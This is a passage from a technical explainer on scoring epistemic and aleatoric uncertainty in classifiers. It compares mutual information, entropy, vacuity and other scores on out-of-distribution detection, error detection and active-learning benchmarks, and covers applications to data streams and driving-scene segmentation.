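| C | 0.55, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.002 |

Only B is above the threshold. C passes because the networks agree, although their prediction is no better than a coin toss. The user needs a second threshold, on the total entropy or the highest class probability, to catch inputs like C. B is a good candidate for labelling, but if the networks are right about C, labelling more examples like it would not help much.

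The threshold is estimated from held-out inputs, so the actual false-alarm rate can differ from the intended 5%, typically by about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 inputs and about 2 points with 100.

An AUROC does not directly measure how many unfamiliar inputs a threshold will catch. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs catches about 75% of unfamiliar ones when the AUROC is 95%, but only about 36% when it is 82%.

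Most flags can be false alarms even with a good score. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the system catches 75 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so only 13% of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar.

### Why a threshold does not transfer

The right threshold depends on the number of classes. Liu and colleagues approximate the mutual information of a concentrated Dirichlet as (K − 1)/(2α0), where K is the number of classes and α0 is the sum of the parameters. When α0 is 50 and no parameter is below 1, the exact value is between 0.017 and 0.020 for three classes and between 0.076 and 0.087 for ten. A threshold of 0.02 would therefore flag none of these inputs in a three-class network and all of them in a ten-class network.

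Dividing the score by its maximum, log K, does not remove its dependence on the number of classes. When α0 = 50 is split equally among the classes, the result is 0.018 with three classes and 0.038 with ten. Vacuity also changes, from 0.06 to 0.20.

Even networks with the same classes can need different thresholds, because the scale of the score also depends on the sampling method and, for evidential networks, on the penalty weight λ. The user therefore has to set the threshold again after changing the method, the network's size, λ or the training set.

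### Early tests on unfamiliar photographs

In 2018, Malinin and Gales trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers, scenes from LSUN, and varied objects from TinyImageNet. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Network and score | House numbers | LSUN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 90.8 | 91.4 | 88.7 |
| MC dropout, entropy | 90.6 | 90.9 | 89.2 |
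| MC dropout, mutual information | 83.7 | 89.3 | 86.9 |
| Prior network, entropy | 98.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Prior network, mutual information | 98.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Prior network, differential entropy | 98.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 |

With MC dropout, mutual information did worse than entropy on every dataset. It also did worse than the entropy of an ordinary network, which runs only once per image. With the prior network, mutual information and entropy did equally well.

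Malinin and Gales explain that the classes in CIFAR-10 are distinct. Few familiar photographs are ambiguous, so high entropy is rarely a false alarm, and subtracting the aleatoric part helps little. In their experiment with noisy digits, entropy lost this advantage and failed.

The prior network's better results than the other methods are weak evidence for evidential scores, because its training included CIFAR-100 photographs as out-of-distribution examples, while the other networks were trained only on CIFAR-10.

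### Comparing measures on the same networks

In 2025, Hofman and colleagues compared mutual information with the sum of the variances and with the zero-one measure, which is zero when all networks agree on the most likely class. They used the same sampled networks for each measure, so only the formula differed. The table shows some of their results as AUROCs in percent. ImageNet-O is a set of photographs that ImageNet networks tend to misclassify with confidence.

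| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Source of samples | Mutual information | Sum of variances | Zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Ensemble of five | 86.0 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Ensemble of five | 87.2 | 86.8 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | MC dropout | 83.5 | 83.0 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet | House numbers | MC dropout | 96.9 | 58.0 | 85.7 |
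| ImageNet | House numbers | Laplace | 99.4 | 95.6 | 98.3 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | MC dropout | 71.1 | 68.8 | 55.0 |

Mutual information had the highest average in all 23 combinations of training data, unfamiliar images and sampling method. Its lead over the sum of variances was at most 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 but sometimes very large on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

Hofman and colleagues suggest that mutual information benefits from the log loss, which penalises overconfident predictions. The number of classes may also matter. Suppose two networks each spread their probability evenly over 100 of the 1,000 classes, with no class in common. They disagree completely, and their mutual information is 0.693 nats, but the sum of variances is only 0.005 because every probability is small. Two networks that split their probability 90/10 and 10/90 between two classes have a lower mutual information,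 0.368 nats, but a sum of variances of 0.32. If networks tend to spread their probability over many classes when they see unfamiliar images, the sum of variances will greatly understate their disagreement.

All three measures in this test were epistemic. The results support choosing mutual information over the other two, but they don't show that it beats the entropy of the averaged prediction, which had done better than mutual information with MC dropout in 2018. Hofman and colleagues also caution that the ranking can depend on the kind of unfamiliar images used.

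### The *probly* benchmark

The 2026 *probly* benchmark by Hofman and colleagues compares whole methods, each with its own score. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a larger ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The "near" images for ImageNet include classes that closely resemble the training classes, while the "far" ones are textures and photographs of wildlife. The table gives selected AUROCs in percent, averaged over three runs.

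| Method | Epistemic score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | None (baseline) | 87.2 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | Mutual information | 90.1 | 92.8 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| The same ensemble | Entropy gap | 91.8 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Ten output layers on one shared network | Mutual information | 50.2 | 49.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 |
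| MC dropout, 100 passes | Mutual information | 83.8 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues | Vacuity | 86.1 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Posterior network | Vacuity | 83.7 | 88.7 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | Feature density | 89.9 | 93.5 | 68.1 | 79.8 |

The ensemble's mutual information beat the single network in all four tests, but by only 0.6 points on the near ImageNet images and 4.1 on the far ones. On ImageNet, training an ensemble took about 25 hours, compared with 3 for a single network. MC dropout was no better than the single network in three of the tests and only 0.1 points better in the other.

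How well mutual information works depends heavily on the source of the samples. The ensemble of ten output layers, which share all the earlier layers, used the same formula as the full ensemble, but on CIFAR-10 its mutual information flagged unfamiliar images no better than guessing. The shared layers may have given unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones, as with the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' work.

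The entropy gap uses the same ten trained networks as the full ensemble, so this comparison isolates the effect of the score. For each class, Hofman and colleagues take the lowest and highest probability that any of the networks gives. They then subtract the lowest entropy from the highest among all probability vectors within these limits. The entropy gap beat mutual information in all four tests, by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

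The difference may come from how much one disagreeing network affects each score. If nine networks are certain of one class and the tenth is certain of another, the mutual information is 0.325 nats. The entropy gap is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes, because the limits on the class probabilities then include everything from 100/0 to 0/100. If a single network's disagreement often indicates an unfamiliar image, averaging over the networks discards useful information.

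The evidential networks did worse than the ordinary network in every test. Hofman and colleagues see this as further evidence that such models do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The result may depend on the settings, since Shen and colleagues reported much higher AUROCs for other evidential losses on CIFAR-10. The use of vacuity instead of mutual information is unlikely to explain it, because the two scores rank these Dirichlets almost identically.

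Deep Deterministic Uncertainty fits a Gaussian to each class's features in a single network and treats an image as unfamiliar if its features have low density. It did better than the ensemble's mutual information at flagging images very different from CIFAR-10, but ten points worse on images similar to ImageNet, so a result on one dataset may not hold on another.

Ray also measured distance in feature space, but trained a small additional network to convert it into a warning. On CIFAR-10 the average AUROC was 94.8%, compared with 88.3% for an ensemble of five scored by the sum of variances. Part of this lead may come from the additional network's training data, which included 5,000 photographs of house numbers and images of random noise, because the test included different images of both kinds. A user who knows what kinds of unfamiliar input to expect can also train the network on examples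 of them, but the result is only weak evidence of how well the method flags inputs nobody anticipated.

### Gradual damage to familiar images

Unfamiliarity can also increase gradually. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity. The correct labels stay the same, so an image of a dog with snow added is still labeled "dog".

The test by Liu and colleagues described in the previous section used four of these kinds of damage. A threshold on any of the evidential scores would flag more images as the damage increased, but the ensemble's flags would follow a different pattern.

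It isn't clear which response is better. If the training set contained no snowy pictures, a rising score makes sense for a system that looks for missing training data. For a system that tries to avoid errors, the score should rise where the network makes more mistakes, but Liu and colleagues compared the scores only with each other and with the severity of the damage, not with the network's mistakes.

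The evidential score may also add little to an ordinary confidence score. Suppose a network starts each parameter at 1 and assigns all its evidence, e, to one class. The vacuity is then K/(e + K), and one minus the highest class probability is (K − 1)/(e + K). Both fall as e grows, so they rank inputs in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the network assigns evidence to several classes.

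Liu and colleagues' test results fit this calculation. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how pure the group of accepted inputs remains as the threshold changes. For the original evidential method trained on CIFAR-10, vacuity gave an area of 79.1% and the highest class probability gave 78.9% when the unfamiliar images were house numbers. With CIFAR-100 photographs, the areas were 84.2% and 84.3% respectively.

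### Catching wrong predictions

Mutual information is a poor choice for deciding which predictions to trust. It leaves out the uncertainty due to ambiguity, and ambiguous inputs often lead to errors, as unfamiliar ones do.

If an ensemble abstains on the inputs with the highest mutual information, it can discard predictions that are more likely to be correct than the ones it keeps. Suppose an ensemble has two networks, and both predict 60/40 on one input. The mutual information is zero, but if the networks are right about the probabilities, the prediction will be wrong 40% of the time. On a second input, one network predicts 99/1 and the other 75/25. The mutual information is higher, at 0.077, but the average prediction is 87/13, so the expected error is only 13%.

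In their 2025 paper, Hofman and colleagues proved which order is best. They considered the average loss on the inputs that remain, averaged over all possible rates of abstention. If n inputs are sorted from most to least trusted, the loss on the input in place j enters every average over at least j inputs. Its total weight is proportional to

1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n

These weights shrink as j grows, so the total is smallest when the inputs with the lowest expected loss come first. If the loss is the number of errors, the best available estimate of the expected loss is one minus the highest average class probability.

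They tested this with random forests on two tabular datasets, one on forest cover types and the other on poker hands. The table below gives the error rate in percent, averaged over all abstention rates.

| Score used for abstaining | Forest cover | Poker hands |
|---|---|---|
| One minus highest class probability | 20.4 | 15.6 |
| Total entropy | 23.4 | 17.1 |
| Mutual information | 27.6 | 22.4 |

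Malinin and Gales had found the same order in 2018 with MC dropout on CIFAR-10. For detecting misclassified images, the AUROC was 92.5% with the highest class probability, 92.0% with total entropy and 90.4% with mutual information. Only 8% of the predictions were wrong, and with errors this rare, the difference was larger in the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting them, which fell from 48.4% with the highest class probability to 37.6% with mutual information.

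In the prior network, mutual information and total entropy detected errors on CIFAR-10 equally well, and both did nearly as well as the highest class probability. In a dataset with few ambiguous images, most errors may come from inputs on which the network has little evidence, and mutual information and total entropy then rise together.

### Choosing which examples to label

Mutual information is most clearly justified in active learning, because the score is the expected information from one label. The experimental results are mixed.

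Hofman and colleagues used the three epistemic measures from their OOD tests to select images for labelling, and compared the results on six datasets, including handwritten digits and medical images of blood cells and tissue. They used MC dropout and ran 50 rounds of selection. For the digits, they started with 100 labelled images and added 100 per round. Selecting with the zero-one measure took the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy, although that measure had been the weakest at detecting unfamiliar images in most of their tests.

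Their explanation is that a label is most useful when plausible networks predict different classes. Mutual information can also be high when the networks predict the same class with different confidence. Learning more about such an input would improve the probabilities but might not change the predicted class, and the experiment measured only accuracy.

In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues compared epistemic scores with total uncertainty and with margin sampling, which selects the inputs whose two most likely classes have the closest probabilities. On two tabular datasets, no method did better than a single network with margin sampling, and most did not beat random selection. Total uncertainty consistently did better than epistemic uncertainty.

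The CIFAR-10 experiment started with 1,000 labelled images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. Ensembles did better than a single network that used margin sampling. Most of this advantage came from the ensembles' better predictions, since ensembles trained on randomly chosen images already matched the single network. Choosing images by total uncertainty again worked at least as well as choosing them by epistemic uncertainty.

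This seems to contradict the experiment by Depeweg and colleagues, in which selecting by mutual information gave much better predictions than selecting by total entropy. But they predicted numbers rather than classes, in a system whose noise varied from place to place, so selecting by total entropy could waste labels where the noise was strong. Hofman and colleagues suggest that in classification, aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, and that labels there help the network place the boundaries.

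Mutual information may also be less useful for selecting many examples at once. The formula values one label at a time, but a thousand high-scoring inputs can be near-duplicates, and after the first few are labelled, the network may have little left to learn from the rest.

### Inputs altered to fool the score

None of these tests included deliberate attempts to mislead the network. An attacker with access to the network can calculate how each pixel affects the uncertainty score, then change an image slightly so that the score is low for an unfamiliar image or high for a familiar one.

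Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) tested evidential models against such attacks in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. Under attack, the scores did not reliably distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones, familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, or altered images from unaltered ones. Training on altered images helped only slightly. Median smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the median score, helped much more. But it runs the network many times per input, and the main practical advantage of an evidential model is that it needs only one run.

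### Changing data streams and unknown objects on the road

Hofman and colleagues demonstrated *probly* on a stream of data with an adaptive random forest, a set of decision trees that updates after every example. When the inputs suddenly moved to a new region, epistemic uncertainty rose briefly, then fell as examples from that region arrived. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed high because the labels there were noisy. A score for missing data should behave as epistemic uncertainty did here, and an operator could use it to notice a change before any labels arrive. However, decision trees base their predictions on local counts, so a neural network might not respond in the same way.

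Self-driving cars need to notice objects that were not in their training data. A segmentation network assigns every pixel of a camera image to a known class, such as "road" or "car", and can confidently misclassify an unknown object. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) added a small evidential classifier to such a network. It uses the network's features to classify each pixel as "known" or "unknown". To create training examples of the unknown class, they pasted objects from another dataset into the training images.

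Their flag uses neither mutual information nor vacuity. It is the ratio of the two average class probabilities:

score = probability of "unknown" / probability of "known"

This ratio does not depend on the total concentration. Parameters of (2, 1) and (200, 100) both give a score of 2, although their mutual information is 0.137 and 0.0017 respectively. The evidential loss still affects the score indirectly, because the classifier tends to give little evidence for either class when its training data contained few similar features. Both parameters then stay close to 1, and so does their ratio, whereas an ordinary classifier can produce an extreme ratio for such inputs.

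The method's false-positive rate, averaged over five sets of driving scenes, was 2.5%, the lowest among the leading methods that Hölle and colleagues compared. Its average precision (the area under the precision–recall curve) was 90.9%. The method also consistently did better than the same kind of ratio from an ordinary classifier. This supports the evidential training, but not the use of mutual information as the flag.

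Their choice of score suits the task. Bicycles are rarer than roads and sky in the training images, and earlier detectors often mistook such rare classes for unknown objects. A perfect measure of missing data would also be higher for bicycles than for roads. That would help an engineer decide which pictures to collect next, but it would cause false alarms in a car that has to detect unknown obstacles.
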